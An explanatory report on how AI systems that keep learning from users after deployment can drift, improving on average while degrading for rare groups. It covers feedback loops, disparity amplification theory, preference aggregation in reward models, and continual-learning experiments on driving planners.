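# Performance drift and uneven improvement in AI systems that learn after deployment

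## How AI systems learn after deployment, and what drift means

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its core is a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that applies them to an input. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI explains training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". An untrained model completes it almost at random. Training shifts the weights slightly, over millions of sentences, until the model ranks the likely words highest. Deployment is when the developer puts the model into service and people start to use it.

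For a long time, language models stopped learning before they were deployed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), summarises the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A coding assistant frozen in January knows nothing of a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake on a team's code however often the team corrects it. Developers have therefore built systems that keep learning from their users. Learning after deployment is any change in a system's behaviour that comes from data its operator gathers while the system is in use. The worry is that such a system can improve on average while getting worse for a minority of its users, and that whoever supplies the feedback gains some influence over the answers everyone else receives.

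### Three ways of learning in service

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) represents a model as $P_\theta(d \mid c)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the output $d$ given the context $c$. The context is everything the model takes in before it responds, including the user's request, the conversation so far and any notes or documents that the surrounding software adds. A change to either the weights or the context can therefore change the model's behaviour.

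With live weight updates, the operator updates the model's weights soon after collecting data from current use, sometimes within hours. With batch retraining, the operator collects conversations and feedback over a longer period, trains a new version offline, evaluates it and then releases it. The weights stay fixed between releases. With stored memory, the weights do not change. Instead, software writes notes about past interactions and adds the relevant notes to the context of later interactions. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests stored memory on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. The agent is not told whether it is succeeding while it works, but after a failed task it can receive a correction in the form of a verified sequence of actions for that task.

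The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does not count stored memory as continual learning, because the weights stay the same. The definition above covers both stored memory and weight changes, because both change the answers a user sees. The distinction matters more for repairs, since an operator can delete a harmful note but nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a set of weights. Removing notes still takes some care. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant refer to a fact less often but leaves the original source in place.

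Several leading products combine these methods. As of late 2026 the public record shows the following:

- Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor, uses live weight updates; Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported new versions as often as every five hours.
- ChatGPT uses batch retraining on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and also stored memory, which a background process has compiled from past chats since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*.
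- Claude uses batch retraining on the chats of consumers who allow it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*; the developer Manton Reece remarks that it "has dreams too", meaning background memory of the ChatGPT sort (Reece (2026) is a user's note, not company documentation).
- GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, feeds batch retraining: The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* gives 24 April 2026 as the start date for using data from individual plans, unless the user opts out.
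- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, keep stored memory in plain text files, which Reece finds fairly transparent.

Live updating and batch retraining differ more in speed than in kind. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, so its users get a rapid series of fixed models. The Oxford group describes a hypothetical assistant that changes more continuously, with weights that shift as users accept or reject its suggestions. Batch releases have also become frequent. In May 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model for all users but let paying users keep the older one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). In September, news coverage collected by Last Week in AI (2026) put the launches of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol a week apart. Not all of this change comes from learning after deployment.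 New methods or purchased data may shape a new version more than data from its predecessor's users, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributed.

An update replaces the version in service with a changed one, whether every few hours or every few months. The version it replaces is the deployed checkpoint, which is the natural standard for judging the update. It is disputed whether weights should change in service at all. *The next paradigm* suggests that in-context learning may become good enough to make weight updates unnecessary.

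### From a user's reaction to a training signal

User feedback includes ratings, accepted or rejected suggestions, follow-up messages and whatever other behaviour an operator can log. Where the operator changes weights, the path from a reaction to a new model runs roughly like this:

1. The product records an interaction. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) writes the record as three items: the task, the model's response and the user's next message.
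2. A rule or a second model turns the reaction into a label or a number. A thumbs-up might become 1 and a thumbs-down 0. Without an explicit rating, the operator can look at whether the user kept the code that the model wrote, or sent a complaint.
3. A training program adjusts the weights so that responses with good scores become more probable and responses with bad scores less so.
4. The operator runs the changed model through a release gate, a set of tests that an update must pass before it replaces the deployed checkpoint.
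5. The new version goes into service, and its interactions supply the next round of records.

Developers can make the adjustment in the third step in several ways. The simplest is to keep only the responses that users approved of and train the model to imitate them. Another is to take two responses to the same request and make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, each response the model produces receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to increase the expected reward. Since most responses never get a rating, developers often train a separate reward model to predict the rating a person would have given, and use its predictions in place of real ratings.

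AI systems can also learn without scores. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that shows the model its user's follow-up message and computes how it would have responded had it seen that message first. Training then moves the original response toward the revised one. On real conversations from a public collection, this improved instruction-following on standard benchmarks without harming other abilities. The method works because a follow-up, unlike a thumbs-down, often contains the correction itself ("I meant the 2024 figures").

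In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a small version of the whole loop in which the interpreting step is easy to inspect. A language model attempts 30 tasks a day for a simulated user. In one arrangement, a separate, frozen model reads the user's request and reaction, but never the result, and gives one of five verdicts: 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for partly wrong, 0 for wrong, and "null" when the reaction doesn't show how well the attempt went. Silence, a "hmm", and any reaction the frozen model can't interpret confidently enough all count as null. Attempts that receive 100 or 80 become lessons, with the 80s counting half as much. Each night a training program uses those lessons to fit a small add-on to the language model's weights, and the updated model starts the next day's work.

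This loop depends on users' reactions accurately reflecting the quality of the work, and often they do not. An early version of Kongsilp's reader interpreted "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with confidence above 0.9. A better reader cannot fix the problem when users do not know the outcome themselves. In a customer-service test where the simulated customer saw only the conversation and not the database behind it, the reader interpreted the reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

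A user's reaction can be a poor guide to what a system should learn for two further reasons. First, it may not show where a change should apply. A user who asks for a shorter answer may want brevity always, only in emails, or only today, and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* treats this choice of scope as a separate problem. Second, people who rate responses have extra influence on training, and they may not resemble those who don't. OpenAI tells users that clicking a rating button can send the entire conversation into training, even if they have otherwise opted out. Anthropic makes a similar exception for business customers, whose data it excludes from training by default.

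### Where drift comes from

Drift is a change over time in how a system behaves or how well it performs, measured against a fixed reference. The reference might be a set of questions with known answers, or a standard such as the share of requests handled correctly. The choice of reference matters because drift has three causes, and a given reference may reveal drift from only some of them.

A system's performance can fall because the world changes, even if the system stays the same. A coding assistant that has no information about a library released in March can still answer its January test questions correctly, so a fixed set of questions shows no drift even as the assistant's success on current requests falls. Stored notes can also become outdated. OpenAI gives the example of a memory that a user is travelling to Singapore, which becomes false when the trip ends. OpenAI's newer memory process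 rewrites such notes as time passes.

The system itself can change, through an update or through new notes in memory. A fixed set of questions is the right way to measure this, because any difference in the answers beyond ordinary randomness must come from the system. One common change is forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability when training on new data alters the weights that ability depends on. Researchers have known about forgetting since the early days of neural networks, and Kongsilp reviews the usual remedies. One is replay, which mixes stored older examples into each new round of training. Kongsilp's own loop replays only the 150 most recent training examples each night, so the oldest examples still drop out. The Oxford group points out that a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests depends on the same weights and has no special protection, so an update could weaken it too.

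The hardest cause to isolate is a loop in which the system changes the data it will learn from next. In Kongsilp's set-up, the model trained each night produces the next day's attempts. If the judge accepts a failed attempt, training makes that kind of failure more likely, so the judge has more such failures to accept the next day. Real users who get poor answers to one kind of question may also stop asking it, which leaves fewer examples from which the system could improve. Comparing two versions on the same questions will show the resulting fall in quality but not the loop that caused it. To identify the loop, an operator would need something like a group of users who stay on the old version.

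### How an average can rise while rare cases get worse

Suppose that common cases make up 95% of a system's traffic and rare cases the other 5%. The rare cases might be requests in a minority language, or questions about an unusual illness. An update raises accuracy on common cases from 90% to 92% and lowers it on rare cases from 80% to 60%. Per 10,000 requests:

| | Requests | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
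|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 9,500 | 8,550 (90%) | 8,740 (92%) | +190 |
| Rare cases | 500 | 400 (80%) | 300 (60%) | −100 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,950 (89.5%) | 9,040 (90.4%) | +90 |

The overall figure goes up by 0.9 percentage points, and a release gate based only on it would pass the update. But errors for users with rare cases have doubled, from 100 to 200. This is uneven improvement, a rise in average performance that hides a fall for some group of cases or users.

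The change in the average is a weighted sum, $0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times (-20) = 1.9 - 1.0 = 0.9$ points. Because each point on common cases counts nineteen times as much as a point on rare ones, a two-point gain on common cases could offset a 38-point loss on rare ones. Accuracy on rare cases could fall from 80% to 42% before the average stopped rising.

Splitting the score by group reveals the problem if someone has labeled the group, but it doesn't show what happened to individual cases. A negative flip is a case that the deployed checkpoint handled correctly and the updated system gets wrong. In the example there must be at least 100 negative flips, because rare cases lost that many correct answers on balance, but there could be many more. The updated system makes 960 errors in all. It may have fixed every old error and made 960 new ones, in which case more than one in ten of the requests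 that used to work now fail. The only way to find the actual number is to run both versions on the same inputs. Negative flips can also occur without uneven improvement, when every group gains on balance but some people in each group lose a correct answer they relied on.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The example shows that uneven improvement is possible, but not that it is common or that learning from users makes it more likely. Theorists can prove that rare users must lose out under stated assumptions about how users behave and what the system optimises, but real users may not behave that way. Controlled experiments can establish causes. Kongsilp ran the nightly loop 127 times, for up to a simulated year, and varied mainly who judged the attempts, so differences in the outcome are largely due to the judge. The setup was less realistic than a deployed system, however, because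 the models were small (0.6 and 1.7 billion weights) and the users were simulated.

Measurements of deployed systems reflect real use, with real stakes, but several causes of drift usually act at once, and outside researchers can't see the traffic or the weights. Incident reports can prove that a failure happened and sometimes show how, but they are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because a sudden change that annoys millions of people makes the news, while a slow decline on 5% of requests may go unnoticed.

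## Theory: why learning from the average can fail rare users

Most training methods lower the average loss over the examples an operator has collected, where loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. As with the average score discussed earlier, each group of users counts in proportion to its share of the data. This weighting alone can make an update hurt a rare group. Under some assumptions about how users react, the harm can also grow from one update to the next.

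### A single training step

Suppose that a common group supplies a share $a_c$ of the data and a rare group supplies the remaining share $a_r$. Each group has its own average loss, $L_c$ or $L_r$, and each loss has a gradient, $g_c$ or $g_r$, which is the direction of weight change that would raise that loss fastest. Training moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance against the gradient of the overall average:

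$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(a_c\, g_c + a_r\, g_r)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, the change in a group's loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient with the movement of the weights. The rare group's loss therefore changes by

$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta\,\big(a_r |g_r|^2 + a_c\, g_r \cdot g_c\big).$$

The term $a_r |g_r|^2$ is the benefit the rare group gets from its own data. It always lowers the group's loss, but the group's small share scales it down. The term $a_c\, g_r \cdot g_c$ is the side effect of training on everyone else's data. It is positive when both groups need similar changes to the weights, so that the rare group benefits from data it did not supply, and negative when they need conflicting changes.

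Even a slight conflict between the two gradients can harm the rare group. Suppose the rare group supplies 5% of the data, both gradients have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.1, so they are almost perpendicular. The bracket is then $0.05 - 0.95 \times 0.1 = -0.045$, so the rare group's loss rises by $0.045\eta$, while the common group's loss falls by $0.945\eta$ and the average falls by about $0.896\eta$.

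In general, the rare group loses whenever the cosine is below $-\,a_r|g_r| / (a_c|g_c|)$. With gradients of equal length, that threshold is −0.053 for a group with 5% of the data and −0.010 for a group with 1%, so even slight conflict harms the rarest groups. A badly served group often has a longer gradient because the model has more to correct, and the extra length partly protects the group. A gradient three times as long moves the 5% group's threshold to −0.16.

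This calculation holds only for small steps, and it doesn't show how often gradients conflict in real models. But some conflict is unavoidable if no setting of the weights is best for both groups. At the minimum of the average loss, $a_c g_c + a_r g_r = 0$, so the two gradients point in opposite directions, and any small change to the weights that helps one group hurts the other. That minimum depends on the groups' shares, so if the rare group's share falls, retraining moves the model towards what suits the common group.

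### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out what happens when each group's share depends on how well the model serves it. A badly served group loses users, supplies less data and is then served worse, a loop they named disparity amplification. They describe each round of the loop in three steps.

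1. The operator trains on data from the current users and minimises the average loss.
2. Group $k$ experiences an average loss $R_k$, and a fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of its users stay. This retention function $\nu$ falls as the loss rises.
3. A fixed number $b_k$ of new users join the group, however good or bad the service has been.

If $\lambda_k$ is the expected number of users in group $k$, then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k .$$

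In their opening illustration, a classifier starts with similarly high accuracy on two groups of equal size, and 1,000 new users join each group every round. Random fluctuations leave one group with slightly fewer examples. Retraining then favours the larger group a little, and after 500 rounds the data contains almost nobody from the smaller one.

Whether a fair state survives such fluctuations is a question about stability. Take $K$ groups of equal size with equal losses $R$. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that this state is unstable if

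$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\, H^{-1} \nabla L^{\top}\big) > \frac{1-\nu(R)}{-\nu'(R)/K}.$$

The left side measures how much a small change in the mix of users shifts loss from one group to another. Here $\nabla L$ is a matrix of the groups' gradients, $H$ is the curvature of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The left side is large when the groups' gradients are large and point in opposing directions. The right side measures how stable the user numbers are. It is large when many users leave each round regardless of loss, so that newcomers keep restoring the balance, and small when departures depend strongly on loss.

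In the simplest example, the model is one number, $\theta$. Users in one group want it to be +1 and users in the other want −1. The loss is the squared distance from what the user wants, and retention is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. With equal groups the best choice is $\theta = 0$, which gives everyone a loss of 1. At that point the two groups' losses have gradients of −2 and 2 and a curvature of 2, so the left side of the stability condition is 4. The right side is $2(e-1)$, about 3.44. The left side is larger, so the fair state is unstable.

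When a group's loss is 1, about 36.8% of its users stay each round, so a group of 100 needs 63.2 new users per round to stay the same size. Suppose chance has instead produced groups of 105 and 95.

| | Larger group (wants +1) | Smaller group (wants −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Users now | 105 | 95 |
| Loss at the new average, $\theta = 0.05$ | 0.9025 | 1.1025 |
| Fraction who stay | 40.6% | 33.2% |
| Users who stay | 42.6 | 31.5 |
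| Users next round, with 63.2 arrivals | 105.8 | 94.7 |

The gap has grown from 10 users to 11. At first it keeps growing by about 10% per round, so it doubles in about seven rounds. Eventually $\theta$ approaches +1. The larger group's loss approaches zero, and the group keeps growing. The smaller group's loss approaches 4, where fewer than 2% of its users stay, so it shrinks to about 64 people, nearly all of them new arrivals who are about to leave.

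The average loss over current users falls throughout, from 1 towards 0. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) points out that, in this model generally, overall accuracy can rise because the group with falling accuracy carries less and less weight in the average.

The result depends on the retention function, and making users more sensitive to loss can, surprisingly, make the fair state stable. If users were twice as sensitive, with retention of $e^{-2 \times \text{loss}}$, the right side of the condition would be about 6.4, which is enough for stability. About 86% of the users in each round would be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from each group. The loop therefore occurs only if users stay long enough for past quality to shape the user base. The result also depends on how the model averages. If the loss is the plain distance instead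 of its square, the best $\theta$ jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size, and no retention function can make the fair state stable.

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, proved a more general version for two groups. Their main condition is that a rise in one group's share leads to decisions that retain more of that group and fewer of the other. If this holds and the system starts out small, a group's share that begins to fall keeps falling. It need not reach zero. When the users' characteristics stay fixed, the ratio of the two groups' sizes settles, under several common decision rules, at

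$$\frac{b_1}{b_2} \times \frac{1-\pi_2}{1-\pi_1},$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the arrivals per round and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the final retention rates. With equal arrivals and retention of 90% and 80%, one group ends up twice the size of the other. A gap that looks modest in any single round therefore has a large effect on the data. Zhang and colleagues assumed the departure rule, including in a test on real income data, because that dataset has no record of people joining or leaving.

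Users who leave a service may go to a competitor. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) extends the theory to this case, with several models learning from a stream of users who choose among them. It proves that gradient updates converge to overspecialised models, and it proposes that developers counter this by probing their competitors' models. A rare group could benefit from such a market, but only if some service specialised in it.

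### Training against the worst plausible mix

An operator who knows which group each user belongs to could break the loop by tracking each group's loss and protecting whichever group is worst off. Often the operator doesn't know this, or even what the relevant groups are. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed distributionally robust optimization as a remedy that needs no group labels. It minimises the average loss under the worst mix of users within a set distance of the observed mix, whereas ordinary training minimises it under the observed mix itself.

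The operator sets that distance by choosing $a_{\min}$, the share of users in the smallest group worth protecting. The method then considers every mix within a chi-squared divergence (a standard measure of how far two distributions differ) of $(1/a_{\min} - 1)^2$. This range is just wide enough to include a population made up entirely of any one group with a share of at least $a_{\min}$. The loss under the worst mix is therefore at least as high as the loss of every such group, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on all their losses.

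This needs only a small change to ordinary training. The operator sets a threshold, ignores every example with a loss below it, and squares the amount by which each remaining loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5, examples with losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1. The worst example counts 25 times as much as the middle one, although its loss is only about twice as high.

A second guarantee covers repeated rounds. Suppose a group makes up more than $a_{\min}$ of both the initial users and the newcomers. Its share never falls below $a_{\min}$ if the robust loss stays below a certain bound in every round, and retention and total user numbers stay within set limits. The bound depends on the retention function, which operators rarely know, so Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify.

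The ceiling is tightest when everyone within a group has about the same loss. It can be loose when a well-served group includes a few people with extreme losses, because the method then focuses on them instead of on the neglected group. The method also gives extra weight to deliberately false data that resembles data from a neglected group. In a simulation of the two-group classifier, the minority's accuracy usually fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of ordinary training but stayed at around 80% with robust training.

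Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the remedy with people, on an autocomplete system. They trained ten simple next-word predictors, five with each training method, on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and the rest in Standard American English. The share of African-American English in the training data ranged from 10% to 90%. Paid online workers then each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one predictor, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would use such a system for their own writing. The study collected 1,000 responses.

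The researchers used these survey answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for every possible mix of the two dialects, then simulated how users would arrive and leave over time. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while both measures fell slightly for the other group. The researchers relied on simulation because a live experiment would have cost too much, so nobody in the study actually stayed with a product or left it. The workers also represented a dialect group by copying its tweets, whether or not they spoke the dialect. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that robust training improves service for a minority dialect, but much weaker evidence that disparity amplification happens in real products.

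Operators who do know the groups can impose a fairness rule, but the wrong rule may not stop the loop. Zhang and colleagues studied a classifier that accepts anyone whose score clears a threshold. They compared four rules: the same threshold for both groups, equal acceptance rates, equal false-positive rates, and equal losses. When users leave because of errors, only equal losses kept the groups in proportion to their arrivals. Under each of the other rules, the simulated user base could end up consisting mostly of one group even when more people arrived from the other. The rule has to equalise whatever drives people away. If people leave because the system rejects them, equal error rates may not keep the groups in balance.

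### When repeated retraining settles

Disparity amplification is one kind of feedback loop between a model and its future training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write $D(\theta)$ for the data that results from deploying a model with weights $\theta$. Retraining finds the best weights for the data that the current model produced, deploys them, and repeats. A model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Their main theorem states that retraining converges to a single stable model if

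$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the data can shift when the weights move by one unit. The constant $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which limits how far the best weights move when the data shift. The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the data or the weights change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so a ratio of 0.5 means the distance at least halves.

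If the data changes too sharply in response to the model, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so with repeated retraining the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. They also show that a stable model need not be the best one. In another of their examples, for certain parameter values, retraining settles at a weight of 0.25, although 0.33 would give a lower loss after accounting for the model's own effect on the data.

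The theorem offers little direct assurance about a chatbot that learns from its users. Neural networks don't generally have losses with the required curvature, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three assumptions fails. Another review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), reports that retraining has reached stable points with neural networks in some studies, but that it can end at different ones depending on where it starts. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This isn't true of a service whose users remember last month's failures, or of the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, in which the current user base depends on every earlier round.

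A stable model can still be unfair to rare users. In the example with groups at +1 and −1, the model stops changing once it has adopted the larger group's value. An operator who saw the updates shrink might conclude that the system was healthy, when most of the smaller group had left.

Recent work has relaxed the condition for convergence. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) treats cases where only part of the data reacts to the model. If at least half of it does not react, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, goes further and allows the model's influence to be arbitrarily strong. Suppose that users' responses combine a stable signal $f^*$, such as the real quality of a video, with the model's own current prediction $f_t$. Retraining then gives

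$$f_{t+1} = \frac{p\,f^* + q\,f_t}{1+\delta},$$

where $p$ is the strength of the signal, $q$ is the strength of the model's influence, and $\delta$ is a penalty that keeps predictions small. If $q$ is positive, retraining converges whenever $\delta$ is greater than $q - 1$. With $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.9$ and no penalty, the error shrinks by 10% each round and the predictions end up matching real quality, even though the model's own influence accounts for most of what users do.

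The final predictions rank items by their real quality when the model's influence is equally strong everywhere, but may not when its influence varies. Suppose video A has a quality of 1 and $q = 0.9$, while video B has a quality of 1.2 and $q = 0.8$. With $p = 0.1$ and no penalty, Hardt's formula gives final scores of 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so the better video ranks lower. An item whose audience depends heavily on promotion gains an advantage over one whose audience would have found it anyway.

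### When the groups don't have to compete

Hardt's result is compatible with disparity amplification because the two theories make different assumptions about what the model can represent. Hardt allows the mix of inputs to change in almost any way between rounds, but in the main version of the theory, the model fits each input separately. A change in how often an input appears therefore doesn't affect the best prediction for it, as long as the input never disappears completely. Hardt also covers models with shared weights, but assumes that one setting of those weights fits all inputs at once, which also rules out a conflict between groups. In an extreme case of Hashimoto and colleagues' model, by contrast, a single number has to serve everyone.

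Large language models fall somewhere between these extremes. They have enough weights to answer requests in Welsh and in English differently, and the request shows which language the user wants. *Stay or Stray* (2026) proves a related result for recommender systems. A system can retain both of two user groups if the groups' average characteristics stay far enough apart throughout, in a precise geometric sense. The recommender can then tell the groups apart and serve each one well. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so groups that fail it may still both stay.

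Two problems remain even for a very large model. The theory assumes unlimited data, but a real system has to learn the needs of a rare group from few examples, and gets even fewer if the group's members leave. Also, some groups send identical requests but want different answers. If the model can't distinguish these groups, extra capacity doesn't help, and the training method determines which group's preference prevails.

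### How pooled ratings override minority preferences

That choice arises whenever developers train one reward model on ratings from many people. The usual method fits the model's scores to raters' choices between pairs of responses, so that a higher score means raters are more likely to choose that response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what these scores represent when the ratings depend on hidden context, meaning information the reward model isn't given, such as the rater's income.

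Their example is a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of students are richer and each loses one unit of benefit when shown the information, while each of the other 20% gains twenty. Showing it would then help students by an average of $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ units. But students would choose it in only 20% of comparisons, because a comparison records which option a person prefers and not how much it matters to them.

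Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally likely, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats another option. With two options this is majority rule, but with more it can override a majority as well as a minority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70% and it wins, although most raters prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both dissatisfied majorities and the erasure of rare but important preferences among the risks of training on pooled ratings.

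The method recovers the right ranking by average benefit if the hidden context acts like random noise that affects every response in the same way. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because income affects some responses far more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Collecting more of the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks would therefore not solve the problem. An operator would need to know who gave each rating or how strongly they felt. But training on strength of feeling could mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

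In *MaxMin-RLHF*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how a group's size affects how often a reward model agrees with that group's choices. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes and trained one reward model on the pooled ratings. The last column below averages the two groups' agreement rates, weighted by their shares of the training data, as an operator's overall average would be.

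| Majority to minority | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Between the 1:1 and 10:1 mixes, the weighted average barely changes while agreement with the minority falls by 28 points. At 42% agreement, the reward model does worse than chance for the minority, so training on its scores would tend to push responses away from what that group wants. Most of the fall happens by the 2:1 mix, which suggests that a group doesn't have to be very rare to lose its influence. The raters are simulated and have deliberately opposed tastes, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but are only weak evidence of how large the effect is among real users.

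Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how far a model trained with a single reward falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. The proof assumes that rewards are a linear function of fixed features of the response.

Their remedy resembles robust training but tries to identify the groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. The language model then trains on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. In a test with one pair of simulated groups, GPT-4 as judge chose the resulting model over the starting model 57.5% of the time by the majority's standard and 60.0% by the minority's. With a single reward model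 and a 10:1 majority-to-minority mix, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. Protecting the minority did not lower the majority's score in that test, though the comparison used only 50 prompts.

Sometimes no compromise between groups is possible. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, one of which preferred answers of 20 to 35 words and another answers of 60 to 90 words. No single answer can satisfy both groups, even though they are the same size. The paper proposes keeping the groups' preferences separate while the reward model learns. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning each user's preferences individually, partly because a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style otherwise gets a model that is wrong on all three. Personalisation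 would remove much of the conflict between groups, but each user's model would have far less data to learn from.

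## Experiments: what updates do to abilities a system already had

The theory shows that an update can hurt a group whose needs conflict with everyone else's, but not how often this happens in trained networks. To find out, researchers keep a copy of a model, train the original on new data, and give both versions the same tests. Most of these experiments test old tasks, which are whole skills missing from the new training data, such as coding or general knowledge. This differs from testing rare cases, because users may request an old task very often, and a rare case may be a small part of the task the update is meant to improve.

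### Updating a driving planner

A driving planner takes in the road layout and the positions of nearby road users, and outputs the path its car should follow. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, tested what happens when developers keep training a planner after deployment. Their benchmark, ContinualDrive, uses two small planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, and seven groups of real driving logs sorted by type of scenario. Each planner learned to imitate the human drivers in one group of logs, then the next, until it had trained on all seven. The researchers compared four training methods:

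- full fine-tuning, which changes all the planner's weights;
- adapters, which are small added modules that learn while the original weights stay fixed;
- adapters with replay of 512 stored examples from each completed group;
- adapters with gradient projection, which tries to remove the part of each weight change that would disturb earlier groups.

Each method ran three times on each planner, twice with the groups in one order and once in reverse, which makes 24 runs.

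One test measured the average distance between the planner's path and the human driver's. In another, the planner drove a simulated car for 20 seconds, so an early mistake could affect the rest of the drive. This test had 56 scenarios, eight from each group. Each drive received a score from 0 to 1, and also counted as a pass if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road in the right direction and made some progress.

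No run measurably improved simulated driving over the deployed checkpoint. Li and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for the change in score and in pass rate, under two ways of simulating other traffic, and none of the 96 intervals was entirely above zero. The table shows the results for one run of each method.

| Planner and method | Score before | Score after | Passes lost | Passes gained |
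|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, full fine-tuning | 0.528 | 0.258 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF, adapters | 0.528 | 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF, adapters and replay | 0.528 | 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
| PlanTF, adapters and projection | 0.528 | 0.406 | 9 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, full fine-tuning | 0.823 | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 0.823 | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters and replay | 0.823 | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |
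| Diffusion Planner, adapters and projection | 0.823 | 0.832 | 1 | 3 |

Across its 12 runs, PlanTF lost 146 passes and gained 56. Its driving score fell in all 12, even though its paths moved closer to the human drivers' paths in 6 of them. With replay, for example, the average distance from the human paths fell from 3.56 to 3.03 metres while the score fell from 0.528 to 0.454, although that drop in score is small enough to be chance. A release check based on distance alone would have approved six updates after which the car scored lower in simulation.

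When the group labelled "stationary" came last, training Diffusion Planner's adapters on it cut the driving score by 0.468 and added 8.2 metres to the average path error on the other six groups. This update accounted for 92% of the driving score the planner lost on groups it had already learned. Training on the group caused damage wherever it came in the order, though about half as much when every group had the same amount of data. The label doesn't explain the collapse, because the labels are historical and often describe few of a group's examples. Li and colleagues also caution that their training recipe may have contributed.

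When the stationary group came last, replay removed almost 99% of the damage with stored examples that amounted to less than 1% of the training data. When the group came first, there were no stored examples to replay yet, and the planner collapsed just as it did without replay. Later updates largely repaired the damage, so an operator who looked only at the final version would have concluded that replay made little difference.

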